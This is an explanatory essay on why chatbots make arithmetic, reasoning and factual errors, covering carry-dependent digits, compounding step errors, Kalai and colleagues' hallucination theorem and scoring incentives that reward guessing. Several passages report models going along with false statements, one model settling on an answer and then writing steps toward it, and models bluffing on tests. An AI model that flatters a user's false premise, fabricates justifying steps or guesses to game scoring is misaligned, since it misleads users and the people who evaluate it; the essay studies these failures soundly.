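A rough size and a last digit are enough for 36 + 59, because only one number fits both, but they are not enough for 4,827 × 6,359. Rounding gives 4,800 × 6,400 = 30,720,000, so the answer has eight digits and begins with 30. The last digit must be 3, because 7 × 9 = 63. The five digits in between are still unknown. The estimate suggests that the answer begins with 307, but the correct answer is 30,694,893. GPT-5's tokenizer would split that into 306, 948 and 93, so a model that answered directly could get the first token wrong.

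The digits in the middle depend on carries. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at zero, and call them $a_i$ and $b_j$. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, give a rule for each digit $c_k$ of the answer and for the carry $r_k$ to the next column. If $t_k$ is the total of column $k$, including the carry into it, and digits that a factor lacks count as zero, the rule amounts to:

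$$t_k=r_{k-1}+\sum_{i=0}^{k}a_i\,b_{k-i},\qquad r_k=\lfloor t_k/10\rfloor,\qquad c_k=t_k-10\,r_k$$

In words, add up all the one-digit products that belong to a column, add the carry from the column before, write the last digit of the total and carry the rest. For 4,827 × 6,359 this gives:

| Column | One-digit products | Total with carry | Write | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×9 | 63 | 3 | 6 |
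| Tens | 7×5 + 2×9 | 53 + 6 = 59 | 9 | 5 |
| Hundreds | 7×3 + 2×5 + 8×9 | 103 + 5 = 108 | 8 | 10 |
| Thousands | 7×6 + 2×3 + 8×5 + 4×9 | 124 + 10 = 134 | 4 | 13 |
| Ten thousands | 2×6 + 8×3 + 4×5 | 56 + 13 = 69 | 9 | 6 |
| Hundred thousands | 8×6 + 4×3 | 60 + 6 = 66 | 6 | 6 |
| Millions | 4×6 | 24 + 6 = 30 | 0 | 3 |
| Ten millions | none | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In long multiplication of two four-digit numbers, the units digit of the answer depends on one of the sixteen digit-by-digit products, while the thousands digit depends on ten, because carries from every column to its right can affect it. A chatbot also writes its answer from left to right, so unless it works the problem out first, it has to write the leading digits before any of the columns whose carries affect them.

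Bai and colleagues observed this difficulty while training small models to multiply two four-digit numbers, with the digits in units-first order to make the task easier. The models soon learned the units, the tens and the leading digit of the product, and later the hundreds. They never learned the other four digits, which in the example above are 0, 6, 9 and 4. Fewer than 1% of their complete answers were right, and a model with twelve layers instead of two did no better.

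The network was large enough for the job. Another two-layer model reached 100% after the researchers trained it on examples with written working and then gradually removed the working. It had learned to compute products of pairs of digits early, store them, and fetch the ones it needed for each column. A third model succeeded without written working when it was also trained to predict the running total. With ordinary training, a model seems to learn only the easy digits because nothing pushes it to store the products needed for the middle ones. These tiny models only multiply, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a commercial chatbot, but it does explain why an answer can have the right length, beginning and ending and still be wrong. An incorrect product such as 30,714,893 would pass a check of its size and last digit.

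### Written steps and calculators

The obvious cure is to write the working down:

- 4,827 × 6,000 = 28,962,000
- 4,827 × 300 = 1,448,100
- 4,827 × 50 = 241,350
- 4,827 × 9 = 43,443

The four results add up to 30,694,893. With these partial results written down, the model no longer has to handle sixteen products and all the carries at once. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) takes this further by placing the digits in a grid, as on squared paper, so that every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 adjustable numbers (commercial models have billions) then multiplied perfectly, even when the factors were 683 times as long as those in its training. The paper concludes that multiplication looks hard only when the digits are written in a single line.

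Models can also make mistakes in their written working, as Qwen3-8B did when it got the partial products right but added them incorrectly. A calculator prevents these mistakes too, if the model uses it. *AI-rithmetic* found a few errors even in the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, which happened when the model did the sum without running any code or copied the code's result incorrectly.

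Measurements from 2026 suggest that the leading models have nearly stopped making mistakes in ordinary calculation. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten language models on 220 problems, which were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. These three made mistakes only in sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. They were apparently working without calculators, since a calculator would almost certainly have got those sums right.

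There were only 20 problems of each length, too few to rule out occasional errors. A model that gets 2% of products wrong would still answer all 20 correctly about two times in three. But someone who asks one of these models to split a restaurant bill can expect the right answer nearly every time. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers looked exactly like its right ones, so a user who got a wrong total would have no warning.

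Smaller models are still much worse. Five models with downloadable weights got between 149 and 199 of the 220 problems right, and most of their misses came from reaching the output length limit before finishing. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model small enough to run in a web browser, got 23 right when it answered directly and only 3 when it wrote out its working, so writing out steps evidently helps only models that can carry them out.

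Mohsenvand then made that small model exact by changing its input. The model now reads three cells of a worksheet at a time and writes a digit and a carry, and conventional software moves it to the next cells. Only 2,446 different inputs can occur, and the model was right on all of them. A computer-checked proof shows that its steps are then correct for numbers of any length. The same paper proves that this kind of guarantee is lost if each step can also read the earlier steps, as it can in a chatbot's written working. A model could then pass any finite set of tests and still fail on a longer problem. Testing alone therefore can't rule out that a leading chatbot will fail, though the proof doesn't show that one will.

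### How errors compound

A long solution gives a model more chances to go wrong. If every step is right with probability p, and mistakes in different steps are independent, the chance that n steps are all right is:

$$P=p^{\,n}$$

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, a 100-step solution is entirely right about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%. A model that looks almost perfect on short problems can therefore be unreliable on long ones, and a small improvement per step can make long solutions much more reliable.

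Carrying in long addition fits this formula quite well. *AI-rithmetic* found that models behaved largely as if they had a separate, fixed chance of a slip at each borderline column, where the digits add up to 9 or 10. Two random 100-digit numbers have about 19 such columns. A model that slipped on 1% of them would avoid carrying errors in about 83% of sums, compared with 38% for a model that slipped on 5%.

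In longer reasoning the assumption of independence often fails, and it can fail in either direction. For instance, a model can check its work. One method, casting out nines, replaces each number with its remainder after division by nine, which can be found by adding the number's digits and taking the remainder of the sum. When multiplying 4,827 by 6,359, the remainders are 3 and 5. Their product, 15, has remainder 6, so the correct answer must too. The digits of 30,694,893 add up to 42, which leaves 6. The digits of the wrong answer 30,714,893 add up to 35, which leaves 8, so the check catches the error.

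Casting out nines detects roughly eight in nine random errors. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, runs a check after each step that detects the same share of errors, and corrects whatever it finds. About one step in 900 then stays wrong, and the chance of getting all of 100 steps right rises from 37% to about 89%. The formula still holds, but the error rate in it is now the rate of uncorrected errors.

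A check has to differ enough from the original work, because a model that repeats a calculation may repeat the mistake. Li and colleagues used error detectors to choose among 64 solutions from a Llama model, and also tried picking the most common answer. This was right for 88% of the grade-school problems but only 48% of the harder ones. On about half of the harder problems, then, the same wrong answer came up at least as often as the right one. If the 64 attempts had gone wrong independently, the wrong answers would have scattered and the right one would usually have been the most common. That was a 2024 model, and a modern one would score far higher, but there is no reason to think that repetition has become an independent check.

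Once a chatbot writes a wrong line, every later line may build on it, and a reader who checks each line only against the one before will find nothing wrong after the first mistake.

AI systems now produce correct proofs of roughly 1,000 steps. For a proof of that length to have a 90% chance of being right, no more than about one step in 10,000 can contain an uncorrected error, so these systems must either make very few errors or find most of those they make. Critics sometimes use the formula to argue that language models can't sustain long reasoning, but that argument assumes a fixed error rate per step, and these results are hard to reconcile with a rate as high as 1%.

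### Misread problems and proofs of false statements

A solution can also go wrong before the first calculation. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a study of when models should use tools, draws on school word problems in which other researchers had replaced the small numbers with huge ones. In one, a robe takes 2,287,720 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and the task is to find the total. The answer is 3,431,580. The same reasoning would give 3 if the robe took 2 bolts of blue fibre.

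Problems like this separate understanding a question from calculating the answer, which school tests usually measure together. A model that answers 3,431,480 has interpreted the question correctly but miscalculated. One that answers 1,143,860 has calculated correctly but reported only the white fibre. Redoing the arithmetic on a calculator would correct the first error but not reveal the second.

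An unjustified step is harder to see because it may be true. For example, a chatbot might claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from zero upwards, check a dozen cases, remark that the pattern clearly continues, and present this as a proof. The formula does give a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The chatbot was right about each case it checked, but wrong to assume that the pattern would continue.

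Any "proof" of a false statement must contain at least one bad step, however convincing the rest looks. A chatbot asked for one should say that the statement is false, ideally with a counterexample. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev built a test of this called *BrokenMath* (2025). They took problems from that year's mathematics competitions, used a language model to turn them into false statements, and had an expert review the results. GPT-5 did best of the models they tested, but it went along with the false statement 29% of the time. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so the figure is out of date as a measure of current chatbots. It is still striking, because the same model could solve many competition problems when the statements were true.

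A capable model may offer a proof of a false statement because it starts from the conclusion. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a discussion of Anthropic's research, describes a mathematical example in which Claude settled on the final number of a calculation and then found steps that led to it. A reader would assume that the steps had produced the number. A request to prove a statement supplies the conclusion in advance, so a model that works this way only needs to write plausible steps towards it.

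This failure is more like the notes telling people to replace Tylenol with acetaminophen than like an error in long multiplication. In both cases the user supplies the false claim, and the model could detect it but doesn't. Some mathematical errors may therefore share a cause with some dangerous advice but not with other mathematical errors. Better arithmetic would not fix this failure, because the model would still need to question the request.

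### The errors that remain

AI can now do some of the hardest mathematics. It has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, open since 1859. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an internal model had solved or made progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields.

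The next day OpenAI withdrew three of them because of one sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that it was unsurprising that one error had spread to three papers and that more errors would probably be found.

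Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, and the 14 revisions bring the share to 2.4%. These figures are lower bounds, because mathematicians could not have read so much work in one day. The withdrawn papers still help show what kind of error occurred. A sign error does not imply a lack of mathematical insight, since mathematicians make them too. Under the compounding formula, one would expect even a very reliable author to make one slip in a long argument. Such slips matter more here because an error in one result can carry over to others that build on it, and because a model can produce hundreds of papers before anyone has read the first. Proof checkers can catch these mistakes when the proof is written in a formal language.

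At this level it is also hard to tell whether an answer is wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts reviewed answers that an automatic grader had rejected on two sets of difficult questions, many of which require long calculations. The grader rejected 98 answers to 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The reviewers attributed 86 of these rejections to faults in the questions or official solutions, 4 to the grader and only 8 to the model. In the second set, on the theory of solids and liquids, 30 of the 50 questions were faulty. Published error rates on very hard questions may therefore mostly reflect mistakes in the questions or their official solutions. These were physics questions, and a theorem leaves less room for dispute, but answer keys for mathematics tests can also be wrong.

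Chatbots still make undeniable errors on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, grouped into families of four close variants. Each family is based on a question that at least one of five strong models got wrong at least once in four attempts, so the questions cover known weak spots and are not a sample of what people normally ask.

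Researchers at Google tested 18 models. The best five were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family, and the weakest models' scores fell much further. Yet each of the five could solve at least one variant in every family when it had several attempts. The models mostly have the ability a question requires but sometimes fail to apply it.

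Only 12 of the 544 questions fall under general arithmetic. That may partly reflect what the researchers found interesting, but questions qualified only if a strong model had got them wrong, so it is also weak evidence that strong models now seldom get simple sums wrong. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The share depends on how many picture questions the collection contains, so it doesn't mean that 73% of all chatbot errors are visual.

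Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text. This would make sense if the models misread the picture at the start, because their later reasoning depends on that reading. Counting mugs is barely mathematics, and the difficulty is in seeing them. But people often give chatbots photographs of receipts, graphs and homework. A model that reads a 3 as an 8 on a receipt can add up the column correctly and still give the wrong total.

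## Whether one statistical cause explains all three

Kalai and colleagues argue that seemingly unrelated chatbot errors, such as misreading a receipt and inventing a thesis, have something in common. Their theorem links every error a base model writes to a simpler failure, the inability to tell good text from bad. If this view is right, fabricated citations, wrong sums and dangerous advice all occur where a model can't make this distinction.

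### Telling valid text from errors

Kalai and colleagues divide the set of plausible texts, $\mathcal{X}$, into valid texts, $\mathcal{V}$, and errors, $\mathcal{E}$. For hallucinations, $\mathcal{E}$ contains every plausible text with at least one falsehood. But the mathematics works for any choice of errors, including misspellings, so it could in principle cover wrong sums and bad advice.

They then imagine a test called "Is-It-Valid". Half of the items are valid texts, as common in the test as they are in the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. The task is to label each item as valid or not. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every text a probability. If the probability is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors, we count the model as labelling the text valid. Otherwise we count it as labelling the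 text an error. The theorem is:

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\cdot\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta$$

- $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the base model produces an error when it generates text.
- $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of test items that it labels wrongly.
- $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is usually tiny, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
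- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. Take all the texts that the model gives a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Then $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives them and the share of real text that they make up.

Suppose the training text contains nothing about when a certain person was born, and a base model has to complete a statement of that person's birthday. One completion is valid and 364 are errors. The model therefore gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so it labels all 365 statements as errors. It is wrong only about the true one, which makes up half of the test, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No statement is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is 0. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

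The proof deals separately with the two ways a model can fail the test, one of which is to label an error as valid. Each error makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, and the model labels an error valid only if it generates that error with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, which is twice the error's share.

A model can also label valid texts as errors. Suppose the texts it mislabels this way make up 30% of real writing, and therefore 15% of the test. A calibrated model puts about 30% of its own probability on texts below the threshold. Each valid text below the threshold gets at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together they get at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, which is very little. Almost all of the 30% must therefore be on errors. For both kinds of mistake, the model generates errors about twice as often as it makes that mistake in the test.

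A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood. This is consistent with the theorem, because such a model puts all its probability on a phrase that is uncommon in real text, which makes $\delta$ close to 1 and lowers the minimum error rate to around zero. The theorem therefore guarantees errors only for models that imitate their training text fairly well.

Pretraining produces this sort of calibrated model. If a model gave its high-probability texts too much or too little probability in total, multiplying all those probabilities by one number would improve its predictions, so training tends to correct the error. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test and that post-training made it less so.

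### Facts that appear once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) calls facts like the unknown birthday arbitrary. No rule predicts them, so a model has to see them to get them right. Another of the paper's examples is that someone called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A systematic fact, such as 572 < 120,523, follows from a rule that a model could learn from other examples.

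For arbitrary facts, the minimum error rate depends on the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. If the training data contains ten statements about birthdays, with five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one about each of two strangers, the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%, even though half of the four people appear only once.

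This number estimates how much the model has not seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If we remove one of the ten statements at random, there is a 20% chance that the other nine never mention the person it describes. So about 20% of further statements from the same sources should be about people who are new to the model. A calibrated base model will answer questions about these people as often as its training text does, and almost all of its answers will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect errors on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of them appear exactly once in the training data.

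The exact version includes some corrections. With at least 99% probability, a model trained on $N$ examples satisfies:

$$\mathrm{err}+\delta\;\ge\;s-\left(\frac{2}{w}+\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the singleton rate and $w$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any of the questions, which is 364 for birthdays. For a billion examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the two fractions subtract about half a percentage point each, so a calibrated model is wrong at least 18.9% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model is wrong at most about 20% of the time, so for this kind of fact the lowest error rate a calibrated model can reach is close to the singleton rate.

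Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't avoid this, because a calibrated model gives that answer only as often as it appears in the text. The capitals of countries all appear many times, so their singleton rate is zero and the theorem doesn't imply that a model must get any of them wrong. Models rarely get capitals wrong in practice.

### Five causes behind one bound

The theorem applies whenever a model fails to tell valid text from errors, whatever the reason. In a talk presenting the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said the theorem's main use is to let researchers trace hallucinations back to the causes of misclassification, which they understand much better. Kalai and colleagues discuss five of these causes.

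- **Arbitrary facts.** The information was never in the training data, or there was too little of it.
- **Poor models.** The information is there, but the model represents it badly. In the 1980s and 1990s, many language models predicted each word from only the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model sees the same two words, "out of". It can't know whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, so it is wrong at least half the time if both sentences are equally common.
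- **Computational hardness.** A question can have a definite answer that no feasible amount of computing will find. If a cipher is secure, a calibrated model that gives decryptions without the key will almost always be wrong.
- **Unfamiliar prompts.** A question may differ from anything in training, such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true ending.
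- **Errors in the data.** A base model can repeat misconceptions and conspiracy theories from its training text. Post-training reduces some of these.

Letter-counting errors belong under poor models. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, while DeepSeek-R1, which spelled the word out, counted correctly. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the difference must come from how they handle the word. Multiplication errors made without written working seem to have a similar cause, because the question already contains everything needed for the answer.

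A model's inability to tell valid text from errors is less of a common cause than it appears. It applies to both an unknown birthday and a miscounted letter, but a developer can only change it by changing whatever causes it, which differs from case to case. Mentioning a birthday more often in the training data would help the model get that birthday right, but repeating that DEEPSEEK contains one D would not teach it to count the Ds in another word.

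Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to make errors on systematic facts, and they noted that many people would call such mistakes reasoning or arithmetic errors rather than hallucinations. The later theorem covers arithmetic but is compatible with this finding. A good enough learner could pick up the rules of multiplication from enough examples, so a lack of data doesn't make errors unavoidable. Real models can still get products wrong because they are poorly suited to the task.

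The 2024 paper also extends its bound to several types of fact at once. Each type has its own minimum hallucination rate, which depends on how many facts of that type appear only once in the training data and how well calibrated the model is on them. The same model could therefore make few errors about capitals and many about what people ate for lunch. So even among arbitrary facts, the theory gives no single hallucination rate for a model.

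### What explains invented references

The theorem explains invented references poorly, even though references are arbitrary facts because no rule predicts a paper's title. Academics want people to find their work, so a paper tends to appear on its author's web page, in a CV, in several indexes and in the reference lists of other papers. Kalai and Vempala therefore expected few references to appear only once in the training data, except perhaps those to papers published within the last day or so. If a reference appears several times, they see no statistical reason for a model to get it wrong.

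They suggested limited capacity as an alternative explanation. A model may have far more adjustable numbers than there are articles in the world, but those numbers also have to store everything else it has learned. In the journal version of the later paper, Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor representation could be the cause, since a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles made from the same training data. Invented references would then belong in the same category as miscounted letters, although the details are quite different.

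The evidence on citations partly supports this explanation. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-4o could often pick out from a list who wrote an obscure paper, though models usually failed when asked to name the authors themselves. Much of the information was apparently in the model, so it must have been in the training data. But error rates were highest for the least cited papers, and Kalai and Vempala may overestimate how often such papers appear. Developers remove duplicates from their training text and rarely publish it, so outsiders can't count the singletons. Both causes probably contribute, with true singletons mattering most for very obscure or very new work.

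Poor representation seems a more likely cause of the errors about Kalai's dissertation, "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). Kalai is a well-known researcher whose CV and publications are online, so the title probably appeared in the training text more than once, but all three chatbots still gave a made-up title.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained very simple language models on 10,000 IMDb film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. The models generated each item based only on the one before it, so they could join a real director to a genre or year from a different film, much as a chatbot can join a real author to a title the author never wrote. As the singleton rate rose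 from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

The false records rose only half as fast as the singletons. The theorem allows this because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose as singletons increased.

The researchers then trained four small neural models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 made-up biographies. Again, models trained on fewer singletons made fewer false statements. The researchers also tried to miscalibrate the models by repeating some training examples. In one run with the smallest model, where 28% of the facts were singletons, repeating a random 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40%. Miao and Kearns think the model became overconfident about the repeated biographies and so generated fewer uncertain ones.

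The best timing for the repetition depended on the model. The two T5 models improved when it came last, whereas the GPT-2 models got worse when it came last and improved by 8–10% when it came first. However, the small T5 model kept slowly getting better at recalling facts when prompted if it was trained without repetition, and levelled off with it.

These results are good evidence that rarity leads models to make false statements about arbitrary facts, and that a less calibrated model can make fewer of them. They are weaker evidence about commercial chatbots, which are thousands of times larger and learn from much messier text. Miao and Kearns also leave open how repetition affects the learning of systematic facts. A model that sees "17 + 38 = 55" many times might memorise that sum without getting better at addition. If so, a method that reduces invented facts could fail to improve arithmetic,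 or even make it worse.

### Why guessing survives post-training

The theorem is about base models, but most people use chatbots that have also gone through post-training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that never hallucinates would be easy to build. It would use a stored list of questions and answers and a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. Vempala said in the talk that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

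In OpenAI's summary of their paper, Kalai and colleagues say that language models need not hallucinate, because they can abstain when uncertain. They do say that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no answer that anyone could find, but a model can decline to answer those. Storchan (2026), in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, an essay in a French magazine, therefore goes too far in reading the paper as an admission that hallucinations are inherent in the statistical architecture of language models.

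In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know or asked where the user had seen the letters.

Kalai and colleagues' explanation is that developers choose and tune models by their scores on tests, and most tests reward guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p$ points on average, so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday scores better than "I don't know". Of the ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" could still score lower than an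 answer judged fair despite containing hallucinations.

The way tests are scored is a better candidate for a shared cause than the theorem, because developers can change it and its effect isn't limited to arbitrary facts. Two of the ten tests consist of mathematics problems, where a model that can't finish a calculation scores no worse for guessing a number than for leaving the answer blank. Some tests use a language model as the grader, and these graders sometimes accept long wrong answers to mathematical problems, which rewards bluffing even more.

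Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* makes a similar argument, comparing chatbots to a student who writes a made-up essay because there is a tiny chance that it is right. But it blames pretraining, where it says wrong guesses go unpunished, and this isn't quite right. Pretraining penalizes a model for any probability it gives to words that don't come next, so the best strategy is to give probabilities that match how likely each word is. Wrong guesses go unpunished when answers are graded simply as right or wrong.

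Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before answering. If the target is $t$, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right should answer if:

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad p>t$$

The table shows the average score from an answer that is 80% likely to be right.

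| Target $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score if 80% sure | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | abstain |

The first version of the paper, from September 2025, misprints the penalty for a target of 0.75 as 2. The journal version gives the correct value, 3.

For the journal version, Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model 4,326 short factual questions, with and without a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, with Gemini's falling from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for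 each error, the safeguard raised all four scores, and Gemini's went from 0.46 to 0.55.

Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but still answered many questions they should have declined. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores make a useful safeguard look bad, but not that these scores are the reason chatbots guess. Showing that would require evidence of how developers made their decisions. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, because it abstained on 63% of the same questions even though most tests give no credit for abstaining. When it was told that only correct answers counted and that it should make its best guess, it abstained on only 1.5%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly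 above o4-mini's 20.2%. So post-training can produce a model that often abstains by default but will guess when instructed to.

Later work supports the idea that rewards affect guessing. *I-CALM*, a project from April 2026, starts from the argument about incentives and tries to encourage abstention without retraining the model. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) changes the training by rewarding models for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward considerably reduced wrong answers without lowering accuracy much, especially in larger models, and a bigger or smaller reward shifted this balance. The experiments included mathematics problems, which suggests that incentives to guess matter for mathematical errors as well as invented facts.

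### When silence is dangerous

This scoring system doesn't penalize abstaining, which is about right for citations. A lawyer who hears "I don't know of a case on this" can search a legal database, and someone who needs a sum worked out can usually get the answer elsewhere too. But a model that always says "I don't know" would be of little use, as Kate Soule, who manages language models at IBM, points out in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*. For a patient, silence can be harmful. In the NOHARM study, an imaginary adviser that recommended nothing made a potentially severe error in 37% of cases.

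Kalai and colleagues do not include a cost of silence, so the following derivation is the author's own. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer cost $k$ points, and silence cost $m$ points. Answering is better than silence when:

$$p-(1-p)k>-m,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{k-m}{k+1}$$

If a wrong answer costs 9 points, the threshold falls as silence becomes more expensive:

| Cost of silence $m$ | Answer if confidence is above |
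|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0 |

If silence loses no points, the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. If silence loses 4 points, it should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If silence loses as many points as a wrong answer, it should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. A chatbot trained to stay silent unless it is more than 90% sure would therefore handle requests for references well but stay silent too often when someone describes an emergency.

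The theory can account for this. Deducting $m$ points for silence leads to the same decision as having no deduction for silence and lowering the penalty for errors to $(k-m)/(1+m)$. With $k=9$ and $m=4$, the penalty becomes 1, which gives the threshold of 0.5 again. But the right penalty now depends on the patient. Kalai and colleagues accept that penalties should ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. That is reasonable for a general test of factual knowledge, but it leaves out much of what makes advice dangerous.

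A larger problem is that the probability of being right may be the wrong measure. Suppose a chatbot is 95% sure that the patient with a terrible headache and a stiff neck has a migraine. That is above even the strictest target in the table, so the chatbot would answer "migraine" and might suggest rest. Now suppose we score the harm of an unnecessary trip to hospital as 1 and the harm of a missed bleed around the brain as 100. These numbers are invented, but the ratio is hardly extreme. Sending the patient to hospital is then the better choice whenever the chance of a bleed is above 1 in 101, or about 1%, so advice to rest could be bad even if the chatbot is perfectly calibrated and a migraine is likely.

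The theorem fits such cases poorly, even if every reply that omits a vital step is counted as an error. Kalai and colleagues allow any set of errors, but they also assume that the training text contains none. This simplification is harmless for birthdays but much less realistic for health advice, because much ordinary writing about headaches doesn't mention bleeding around the brain. A base model that imitated this writing perfectly would leave it out too, even if it could always tell complete advice from incomplete advice.

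In the theorem, whether a reply counts as an error also depends only on the prompt and the reply. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. They suggest that a later version could include hidden context. Whether advice is dangerous often depends on such context, such as a headache that came on suddenly or a plan to eat the substitute for table salt. Two people can type the same message and get the same reply, which may be fine for one of them and dangerous for the other. Because the theorem requires each reply to be classed as either valid or an error, the classification will be wrong for one of them.

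## Whether a chatbot prone to one error is prone to the others

If invented citations, dangerous advice and wrong mathematics were one kind of failure, a model that was good at avoiding one should be good at avoiding all three. Researchers can check this without knowing the cause by testing the same models for each error and seeing whether the scores correlate.

Newer and larger models do better at nearly everything, so a comparison that includes models from both 2023 and 2026 will show all three errors declining together, even if they are otherwise unrelated. In the same way, primary school children with bigger feet read better because they are older.

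### Safe advice and general ability

In the 2025 version of NOHARM, the benchmark of medical advice, Wu and colleagues found that models' safety had a correlation of 0.61 with their results on GPQA Diamond and 0.64 with their results on LMArena. GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and LMArena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers.

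A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Its square is the share of the variation in one score that goes with variation in the other:

$$0.61^2\approx 0.37,\qquad 0.64^2\approx 0.41$$

About 60% of the variation in safety is therefore unexplained by either measure. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.61 means that in about 71% of randomly chosen pairs of models, the one that is better at science is also safer. A hospital that chose between two chatbots by their science scores would pick the less safe one more than a quarter of the time.

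Some of the unexplained 60% is noise rather than a real difference between safety and ability. Wu and colleagues describe ratings of severe harm as inherently noisy, and two noisy tests can't correlate perfectly even if they measure the same thing. The correlation is also uncertain. If the comparison included all 31 models from that version, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.79. Several of the models also came from the same companies, so the sample is effectively smaller than the number of models suggests.

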